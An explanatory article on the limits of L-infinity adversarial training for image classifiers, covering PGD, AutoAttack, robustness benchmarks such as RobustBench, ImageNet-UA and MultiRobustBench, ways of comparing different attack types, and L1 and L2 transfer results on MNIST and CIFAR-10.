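# Why L-infinity adversarial training does not protect image classifiers against other kinds of perturbation

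## What does L-infinity adversarial training do, and what does it promise?

Image classifiers are programs, today almost always neural networks, that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can usually cause one by altering a picture in ways a person would barely notice. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against this. Developers attack their own classifier during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly.

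Most adversarial training uses a single kind of attack, which can change every pixel in an image, but none by more than a small, fixed amount. This limit is called an L-infinity bound. A classifier adversarially trained only on such attacks (an L-infinity-trained model) becomes much harder to fool with small changes of this kind, but it often stays easy to fool with a large change to a few pixels, a slight rotation or a shift in colour.

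### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. The definition includes the person's label because an alteration can change the correct answer. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct.

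Whether a classifier withstands an attack depends on the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. In the paper's notation, the attacker adds a change δ to an image x whose correct label is y. The attack succeeds if δ is in the allowed set and the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ is not y.

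Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Ideally it would be the share that no allowed change could make the classifier mislabel, but computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have. Croce and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack may find errors that earlier ones missed.

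### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually measure how small a change to an image is with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, however many others change.

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

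Two attackers alter a grey image of three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker changes every pixel by 0.03. The other changes only one pixel, by 0.09.

| Change to the three pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 | 0.09 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| 0, +0.09, 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The L1 norm is the same for both changes, but the L-infinity norm of the second is three times that of the first. An Lp ball of radius ε contains all images whose difference from the original has an Lp norm of at most ε. With an L-infinity radius of 0.031, a common choice, the ball contains only the first altered image. The L-infinity ball is shaped like a box, because each pixel can take any value within ε of its original value, regardless of the other pixels' values.

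### Training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

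$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who searches the ball around each image x for the change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low. The expectation averages the worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D.

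Neither half of this problem can be solved exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner half with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and projects the result back into the allowed set. They approach the outer half by training the network on the images that PGD produces. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supports this method because it shows that moving the network's weights against the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since these networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

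### One training step

Suppose a developer trains on colour images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. For each batch of images, the training program does the following.

1. **Random start.** It adds random noise from inside the ball. A pixel with the value 100 may land anywhere between 92 and 108, say at 103.
2. **Gradient step.** It computes how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel, keeps only the sign of the answer, and moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If that direction is upwards three times running, the pixel goes from 103 to 105, 107 and 109.
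3. **Projection.** It returns any pixel that has left its interval to the nearest edge, so 109 becomes 108.
4. **Clipping.** It keeps pixel values valid. A pixel that began at 252 could go up to 260 under the radius alone, but no image has values above 255, so it stops there.
5. **Weight update.** After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, it computes the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

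In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one round of the attack is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The sign appears because the L-infinity ball gives each pixel its own allowance, and using less of it on one pixel frees nothing for another. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would therefore push every pixel to the edge of its interval, in whichever direction increases the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images at large radii overfits to the narrow set of images that FGSM generates and shows no resistance to PGD.

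To test how thoroughly PGD searches the ball, the same team restarted it from 100,000 random points for individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients, and so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. "Universal" here refers to different ways of searching the same ball, and the conjecture does not cover other kinds of perturbation.

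Adversarial training takes much more computation than regular training because every update requires several passes through the network to build the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

### Why L-infinity, and how large a ball

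Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed set to capture images that look alike to people. They used the L-infinity ball because earlier work on FGSM had treated it as a natural choice, and they called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for future research. The ball is also convenient, because projection means clipping each pixel separately and one number, ε, describes the whole threat model. Researchers then kept using it out of habit. They often tested new L-infinity attacks on the Mądry models, and the leaderboards that followed adopted the same ball.

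The usual radius depends on the dataset:

- MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The usual radius is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black pixel dark grey.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The usual radius is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. CIFAR-100 is a similar set with 100 classes and the same radius.
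- ImageNet, in its standard form, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual radius is 4/255.

These numbers are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. There is a hard ceiling of 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can tell what the picture showed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from these numbers what size of rotation or recolouring would make a fair comparison.

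### How much robustness the training buys

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST at 0.3, robust accuracy was 93.2% against a single 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. On each dataset, the network stayed the same and only the effort put into the attack changed, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified.

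Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and a third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth works without gradients, which helps detect gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to gradient-based attacks and the model looks robust when it is not. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, four published defences keep less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

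On the same leaderboard, the early model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. A network with no adversarial training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Its training method is similar to the one from 2017, with 10 PGD steps of 2/255 and a loss that balances performance on clean and attacked images. It differs mainly in scale, with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

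That entry dates from 2024, and it was still first in April 2026. Two other results come close to it or pass it:

- MeanSparse, a modification of the same model, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A further attack, adapted to get around the added component, brought it down to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second on that basis.
- Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in 2025. Their model uses a different architecture, the vision transformer, and does not appear on the leaderboard.

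As of 2026, the best L-infinity-trained models withstand attack on about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images. Models of ordinary size do considerably worse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network trained with a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training reaches about 50%.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared leaderboard models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower on average. Robustness is even harder to achieve on ImageNet, where the most robust model keeps 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 radius.

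### What the training promises

The min-max formula guarantees that if the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no change inside the ball can make the classifier mislabel that image. Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the main attraction of their approach because it covers a class of attacks instead of a list of known ones.

In practice developers get something weaker, because PGD may miss the worst change and low loss on training images does not ensure low loss on new ones. They can report only that certain strong attacks, searching the ball around each test image, failed on a certain share of the images. Proof requires a verifier, a separate tool that shows mathematically that no change in the ball alters the answer. Certified accuracy, the share of images with such a proof, is a lower bound on true robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds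 can be close, but so far this has come with low accuracy on clean images. One small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, against 32.64% under AutoAttack, but labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

The assumption that labels never change is only approximately true, even inside the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so a score of 100% would not be a sensible target.

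The training objective counts the loss only on images within ε of a training image, so training gives no assurance of robustness outside that ball. Accuracy can fall quickly even under slightly larger L-infinity changes. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues stayed robust at every radius up to 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after. Balls of different norms partly overlap, so the training may also give some resistance to L1 and L2 attacks, but the objective does not require it. Croce and colleagues accordingly call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient.

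Many harmless changes to an image far exceed the allowed radius. A person would hardly notice a picture shifting one pixel to the right, but where black meets white, the shift changes the pixels along the border by the full 255 levels, about 32 times what the CIFAR-10 radius allows.

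## How can robustness to different attack types be compared fairly?

The size of an L-infinity attack is measured in brightness levels, and the size of a rotation is measured in degrees. No formula converts one into the other, so we cannot directly tell whether a 30-degree rotation is a larger attack than L-infinity noise of 8/255. Even papers that test the same kind of noise may use different attack sizes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against L1 noise with a radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used a radius of 12, so the L1 accuracies in the two papers are not comparable.

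The transfer gap is a simple measure of how poorly L-infinity training protects against another attack. It is the robust accuracy of a model trained on that attack minus the robust accuracy of the L-infinity-trained model, with both tested on that attack at the same size. Testing at only one size can be misleading, because the gap depends heavily on the size. It is close to zero when the attacker may warp a picture only very slightly, because both models classify nearly every image correctly, and also when the attacker may warp it beyond recognition, because both models fail. At sizes in between, it may be 50 percentage points.

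Even for a single norm, the choice of maximum perturbation size, or radius, can decide which model looks best. RobustBench ranks models at one fixed radius per leaderboard. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the radius and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under L2 attacks. All ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places under L-infinity attacks. The rankings change because accuracy falls faster for some models than for others as the radius grows. Scionis and colleagues propose a score that needs no fixed radius, the Defense Optimality Index, which measures how far a model falls short of the best accuracy of any model in the comparison across the whole range of radii. They apply it to four norms but not to rotations or recolouring.

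### Choosing a range of sizes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack. Three were L1, L2 and L-infinity noise. The JPEG attack alters the numbers in which the JPEG format stores a picture, and the elastic attack warps the picture smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber. They tested the networks against each type at six or seven sizes, doubling the size each time, which made 32 attacks in all. They suggest two rules for choosing the range:

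1. At the smallest size, a model trained on the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unaltered images.
2. At the largest size, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy even of models trained on it, or distort the images enough to confuse people.

Both rules judge an attack by how well models trained on it perform. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short summary of the team's later work, explains why. An attack that is allowed a large distortion uses all of it only against a strong defence, because a weak defence fails at a much smaller distortion. Judging the attack by the images that fool an undefended model would therefore underestimate its strength.

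To show how a biased range of attack sizes can mislead, Kang and colleagues deliberately left the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L-infinity and L2 attacks out of their own results. In the remaining results, the L1 attack looked stronger than the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic warping. But the full results showed that the L1 attack had looked strong only because its weak versions were missing, and that training on other attacks does protect against mild warps.

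### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

The two rules set the ends of the ε range but not the spacing of the values between them. Doubling ε may make one attack far more damaging but barely change another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that do not depend on how attack strength grows with ε.

One way to apply this test is to relabel the sizes of an attack, for example by squaring each one. This keeps their order but changes the distances between them, and a sound conclusion should still hold. For example, training on elastic warps of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against those warps and lowered it against every other attack type. This conclusion passes the test because it depends only on which accuracies rose and which fell.

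The claim that a model withstands "half as much" warping as another fails the test, because half of a size on one scale is a quarter on the squared scale. An average over sizes can also fail, because if a researcher picks evenly spaced sizes, changing the scale changes which sizes are picked, and so changes the average. Every summary score that averages over sizes has this weakness, and its designers can at best choose the sizes by a stated procedure.

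### Turning size into difficulty: ATA and UAR

Later the same year, the team published such a procedure in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), along with a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The procedure starts from Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). For an attack A at size ε, ATA is the best accuracy against that attack that adversarial training on A can achieve. The training size may differ from ε, since this sometimes gives a better result. The network design is fixed for each dataset (ResNet-50 for the 100 ImageNet classes, the smaller ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10) so that everyone measures against the same standard.

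They use ATA to choose six sizes for each attack:

1. **Smallest size.** They take the largest ε at which a model trained on the attack still scores within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary model scores on clean images.
2. **Largest size.** They take the smallest ε that either pushes the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. **Candidates.** They compute ATA at sizes that double from the smallest to the largest. For Gabor noise, a textured pattern laid over the picture, this gives ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200.
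4. **Selection.** They keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest overall to those of L-infinity noise at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 brightness levels.

The last step provides the closest thing to a common unit because it matches attacks by difficulty. By this measure, an elastic warp of size 4 is about as hard as L-infinity noise of 4 levels, since models trained on these attacks reach accuracies (ATA) of 75.6% and 76.2%. The matching is only approximate. At the largest size, ATA is 12.9% for L-infinity noise but 64.7% for an attack that adds fog.

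The score itself is called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). It is the model's total accuracy over the six sizes, divided by the total ATA and multiplied by 100:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The table below gives a worked example. The ATA values are published values for the elastic attack on ImageNet, but the accuracies of the L-infinity-trained model are **invented** for illustration.

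| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| L-infinity-trained model (%, invented) | 75 | 66 | 36 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 201 |
| Transfer gap (points) | 10.9 | 17.2 | 42.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 21.5 | 201.3 |

The UAR is 100 × 201 ÷ 402.3, or 50.0. Summed over the six sizes, the model has half the accuracy that training on the elastic attack would have given. Using only the two smallest sizes would have given a score of 83, and using only the two largest would have given 8.

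A UAR near 100 means that a model does about as well as one trained on the attack. The score can exceed 100 if the model has a better design than the reference network. Because Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, other researchers need only six tests per attack and no extra adversarial training. But weak attacks count for more in the score because accuracies are higher against them. In the elastic example, the two smallest sizes make up 42% of the denominator and the largest makes up less than 6%.

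mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1 noise, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. It excludes L-infinity and L2 noise because developers commonly train on those.

### UA2 and the competitiveness ratio

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023, with many more attacks and a simpler score. Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is the plain average of a model's accuracy on eight attacks, each at one size:

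$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

Four of the eight attacks (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor) come from the earlier benchmark. The other four overlay wood-like rings, imitate a digital glitch, scatter coloured polygons over the picture or make it look pixelated. Each attack has a low, medium and high size, and "UA2" without further detail means the medium size.

UA2 is easy to compute and read because it is an ordinary percentage. But unlike ATA, it does not use a reference model. If a model has a UA2 of 20%, readers cannot tell from that number alone whether training on the eight attacks would have raised it to 25% or to 80%. UA2 also relies on one size per attack, so a careful reader would check whether a ranking stays the same at the low and high sizes.

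Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, kept the comparison with a trained model but changed the order of the arithmetic. Their benchmark tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 sizes each, 180 attacks in all. For each attack P, they divide the model's accuracy by acc\*(P), the accuracy of a small reference network (ResNet-18) trained directly on that attack. The competitiveness ratio (CR) is either the average of these ratios or the lowest of them:

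$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}=100\times\mathrm{mean}_{P}\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

UAR adds up the accuracies and then divides once, whereas CR divides at every attack size and then averages, which gives weak and strong attacks equal weight in CR. For the invented model in the table, the six ratios fall from 87% at the smallest size to 4% at the largest. Their average is 41.6, compared with a UAR of 50.0, and the worst-case CR is 4.4.

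A drawback of equal weighting is that a small change in the model's accuracy changes the ratio a lot where even the reference network does badly. One extra point of accuracy raises the ratio by 1.2 points at the smallest elastic size and by 4.4 at the largest. The spacing of sizes matters here too. Dai and colleagues use evenly spaced L-infinity radii up to 0.1, so 14 of the 20 are larger than the usual 8/255. Their average therefore mostly reflects attacks stronger than those L-infinity-trained models usually face in training.

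Like any robust accuracy, all these scores depend on how well the attack searches for perturbations that cause errors, and dividing by a reference model's accuracy does not reliably correct for a poor search. Kang and colleagues used 200 attack steps in testing and 10 in most of their training, and found that results with 50 steps differed little. But more steps of the same method may not be enough. Kaufmann and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large network without adversarial training, with L-infinity noise of 4/255. Its accuracy was 15.3% under ordinary PGD but 0.0% under two of the stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The eight attacks behind UA2 all use PGD, so some UA2 scores may be too high for the same reason. Gradient masking can cause similar errors, as it did in some tests on MNIST.

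### Average accuracy and union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a list. It measures robustness to an attacker who tries every attack type on each image and uses whichever works, as a real attacker could. Average accuracy across attacks instead measures robustness to an attacker who picks a type without looking at the image.

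The difference can be large. Suppose two models are tested on the same five images under noise and rotation. A tick marks a correct answer.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, noise | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| Model A, rotation | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| **Model A, union** | – | – | ✓ | – | – | **20%** |
| Model B, noise | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
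| Model B, rotation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| **Model B, union** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | **60%** |

Two models can have the same average accuracy of 60% across several attacks but differ in union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack. If an attacker who can choose the attack for each image fools model A on four images out of five and model B on two out of five, their union accuracies are 20% and 60%. Union accuracy can never be higher than the lowest single-attack accuracy, and it can be much lower if different attacks succeed on different images. On CIFAR-10, Maini, Wong and Kolter report that one model trained on three kinds of noise scored 44.9% against L-infinity attacks, 61.7% against L2 and 39.4% against L1. Its average accuracy was 48.7%, but its union accuracy was 34.9%.

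Tramèr and Boneh define both measures and consider the union more natural for security, while the average shows more clearly how robustness to one type trades off against robustness to another. Union accuracy can fall but not rise as researchers add attacks, so scores from different lists of attacks are not comparable. It is also sensitive to badly chosen attack sizes. Dai and colleagues point out that if one attack is so strong that even the best model can only guess, every model gets a low union accuracy, however well it does on the others. Their worst-case CR corrects for this by dividing a model's accuracy by what is achievable. But it uses the single worst attack for the whole test set, while union accuracy allows a different attack for each image.

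Even the union may understate what an attacker can do, because attackers can mix types. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits the allowance, for instance by rotating a picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and adding noise at half the usual radius. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on both types had a union accuracy of 65.7% but only 56.0% against the mixed attack. On MNIST, the figures were 83.8% and 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

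### Keeping the test attacks out of training

Both versions of ImageNet-UA depend on the test attacks being unforeseen, meaning that developers did not use those attack types to train or tune the defence. ATA is the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, so training on the six test attacks should bring UAR scores closer to 100. The scores would then measure how well the training worked on known attacks and would be weak evidence of robustness to new ones. Kang and colleagues therefore advise against training on these six attacks but encourage training on others.

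Using the test attacks to choose between models can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose a developer trains 20 models on L-infinity noise alone, tests them all on elastic warps and publishes the best score. That score is probably too high, because the elastic attack influenced the choice of model even though the training images contained no warps. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore supply 11 further attacks, including blur, fog and a whirlpool-like distortion. Developers can use these to adjust their methods and save the eight main attacks for the final test.

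Dai and colleagues describe the same issue using a "knowledge set", the attacks that developers use information about when they choose a model. Developers have full knowledge if this set contains every test attack, partial knowledge if it contains some, and no knowledge if it contains none. MultiRobustBench's 180 attacks include L-infinity attacks, so developers of an L-infinity-trained model have partial knowledge of the test, and the model's CR mixes familiar attacks with new ones. The leaderboard lists the share of attacks that each model's training covered. For the model with the highest average CR in the 2023 paper, trained on three kinds of noise, the share was 8.84%.

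### Checking that people still see the same thing

Researchers chose the usual L-infinity radii to keep the correct label unchanged. But snow, warping and coloured polygons can hide the object altogether, and a person would fail to classify such a picture too.

Kaufmann and colleagues used paid raters to check whether people could still recognise the attacked images. Raters chose a label for each image from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. Four people rated each image, and the majority decided the result. They labelled 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones correctly. Accuracy was at least 90% for seven of the eight attacks. For the glitch attack, 80.2% of images were labelled correctly and 16.0% were marked as corrupted or ambiguous.

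These results support the medium sizes for most of the attacks and suggest that a UA2 of about 91% would match human performance. However, the test was lenient. Raters chose from a list of labels, which is easier than naming an object unprompted. They were told that one of the labels was correct and asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. They may therefore have correctly labelled some images that were hard to recognise.

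Other studies test whether people can notice the alteration. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of unrestricted adversarial examples, which are images that people label one way and a classifier another, with no limit on their distance from an original. It found that people could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible. Noticeable changes are a problem for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed, but the images are still valid tests of a classifier because people can still recognize what they show, such as a dog in obviously artificial snow.

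## How well does an L-infinity-trained model resist L1 and L2 attacks?

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training protects fairly well against L2 attacks but poorly against L1 attacks. At the attack sizes researchers usually test, L-infinity-trained models have a robust accuracy of about 60–70% under L2 attacks, roughly ten percentage points lower than models trained against L2 attacks. Under L1 attacks, their accuracy is only about 5–16%, around 50 points lower than models trained against L1 attacks. On MNIST, L-infinity-trained models barely resist either kind of attack.

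### How far each ball reaches

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can change 3,072 values. The usual radii are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table shows what each radius allows, in brightness levels on a 0–255 scale.

| Ball | Largest change to a single value | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
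| L2, 0.5 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
| L1, 12 | 255 levels | 1 level |

The L-infinity ball is the largest of the three for an attacker who changes every value. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels takes the image to a corner of the ball, where the change has the norms

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74 \qquad \|\delta\|_1=\frac{8}{255}\times3072\approx96.4$$

These are about 3.5 times the usual L2 radius and eight times the usual L1 radius. But the L-infinity ball allows the least change to an attacker who alters only a few values. The L2 ball lets one value move by 0.5, sixteen times the training limit, and the L1 ball lets twelve values go from darkest to brightest.

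At their usual radii, none of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls contains another. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, note that the L1 ball would need a radius of 96.4 to contain the L-infinity ball. An L1 or L2 ball fits inside the L-infinity ball only if its radius is at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Even a perfect defence against L-infinity noise therefore covers only a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius and less than a three-hundredth of the usual L1 radius.

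Beyond those radii, the balls still partly overlap. An L2 attacker can move 254 values by 8 levels each without leaving the L-infinity ball, and an L1 attacker can move 382. A model that resists L-infinity noise should resist most such changes.

An L1 attack does not always need to move a few values a long way. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far L1 attacks could move any single value while leaving the total budget the same. They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and network, and none of the networks had adversarial training. With limits of 32 levels or fewer, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. On one CIFAR-10 network, a limit of 8 levels, the same as in standard L-infinity training, reduced the success rate only from 96.9% to 93.0%.

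Undefended networks are thus weak against L1 attacks mainly because they are weak against small changes in general. L-infinity training removes much of that weakness, which gives an attacker more reason to concentrate the perturbation on a few values. Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks varied more in how much the limit hindered the attack.

### The elastic-net attack on the Mądry MNIST model

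Researchers found the weakness soon after Mądry and colleagues published their method. The team had released its MNIST model as a public challenge, in which attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used the elastic-net attack, which looks for a small change as measured by a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms:

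$$\min_{x}\; c\,f(x)+\beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with every pixel of } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here x₀ is the original image and x is the altered one. The term f(x) falls as a wrong class's score rises relative to the right class's, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a set margin κ, called the confidence. The weight β controls how strongly the attack is pushed to leave pixels unchanged. When β is zero, the attack is the same as an older L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image, so a larger κ generally produces larger changes.

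Sharma and Chen made their images from 1,000 test digits by attacking three undefended networks with the same architecture as the Mądry model, then tested the images on the Mądry model. The table gives the results when any wrong label counted as a success, with perturbation sizes averaged over the successful images.

| Attack | Success rate | L1 size | L2 size | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
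| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD with an L-infinity radius of 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

When each attack had to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label, the elastic-net attack succeeded on up to 98.5% of images and PGD on up to 68.5%.

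PGD could also fool the model almost every time if allowed a large enough radius, so the argument depends on how the images look. Sharma and Chen compared elastic-net and PGD images whose largest pixel change averaged 0.8 in both sets. They judged the elastic-net digits much less distorted, since most of their pixels were unchanged, while PGD had covered the whole picture in noise. They add that PGD noise is easy to see even at 0.3, the radius the challenge allowed. In their view, the L-infinity norm alone is a poor measure of visible distortion.

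The evidence for this is a handful of example images, which the two researchers assessed themselves. The changes were also large. At κ = 30, they averaged more than three times the L1 radius of 10 and twice the L2 radius of 2 that later work adopted for MNIST. A milder version of the attack, built on a single undefended network with κ = 10, averaged 10.9 in L1 and 1.9 in L2, but fooled the model on only 11.8% of images. That figure probably understates the weakness, because an attacker who targets the Mądry model directly can do better than one who relies on images made for other networks.

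A larger training radius does not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the model at radii from 0.1 to 1.0. Above 0.3, training failed and accuracy fell to about 11% on both clean and attacked images, which is what a model scores on MNIST by giving the same answer for every image.

### One model for each norm

The elastic-net results show that large L1 and L2 changes can fool the model, but not how much better another model would have done. Tramèr and Boneh made that comparison at fixed radii by training separate networks of the same design on L-infinity, L1 and L2 noise and testing each network on every norm. Each score covers 1,000 test images, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstood every attack they tried in that norm.

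The MNIST results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Trained on | Clean images | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| L-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

L-infinity training made almost no difference to L1 and L2 robustness. The L-infinity-trained model scored 12.1% under L1 attacks, slightly below the undefended model, and 11.3% under L2 attacks, slightly above it. The transfer gaps were 66.4 points for L1 and 60.5 for L2. The models trained on L1 and L2 noise also got almost nothing right under L-infinity attacks, though L1 training largely protected against L2 attacks and vice versa.

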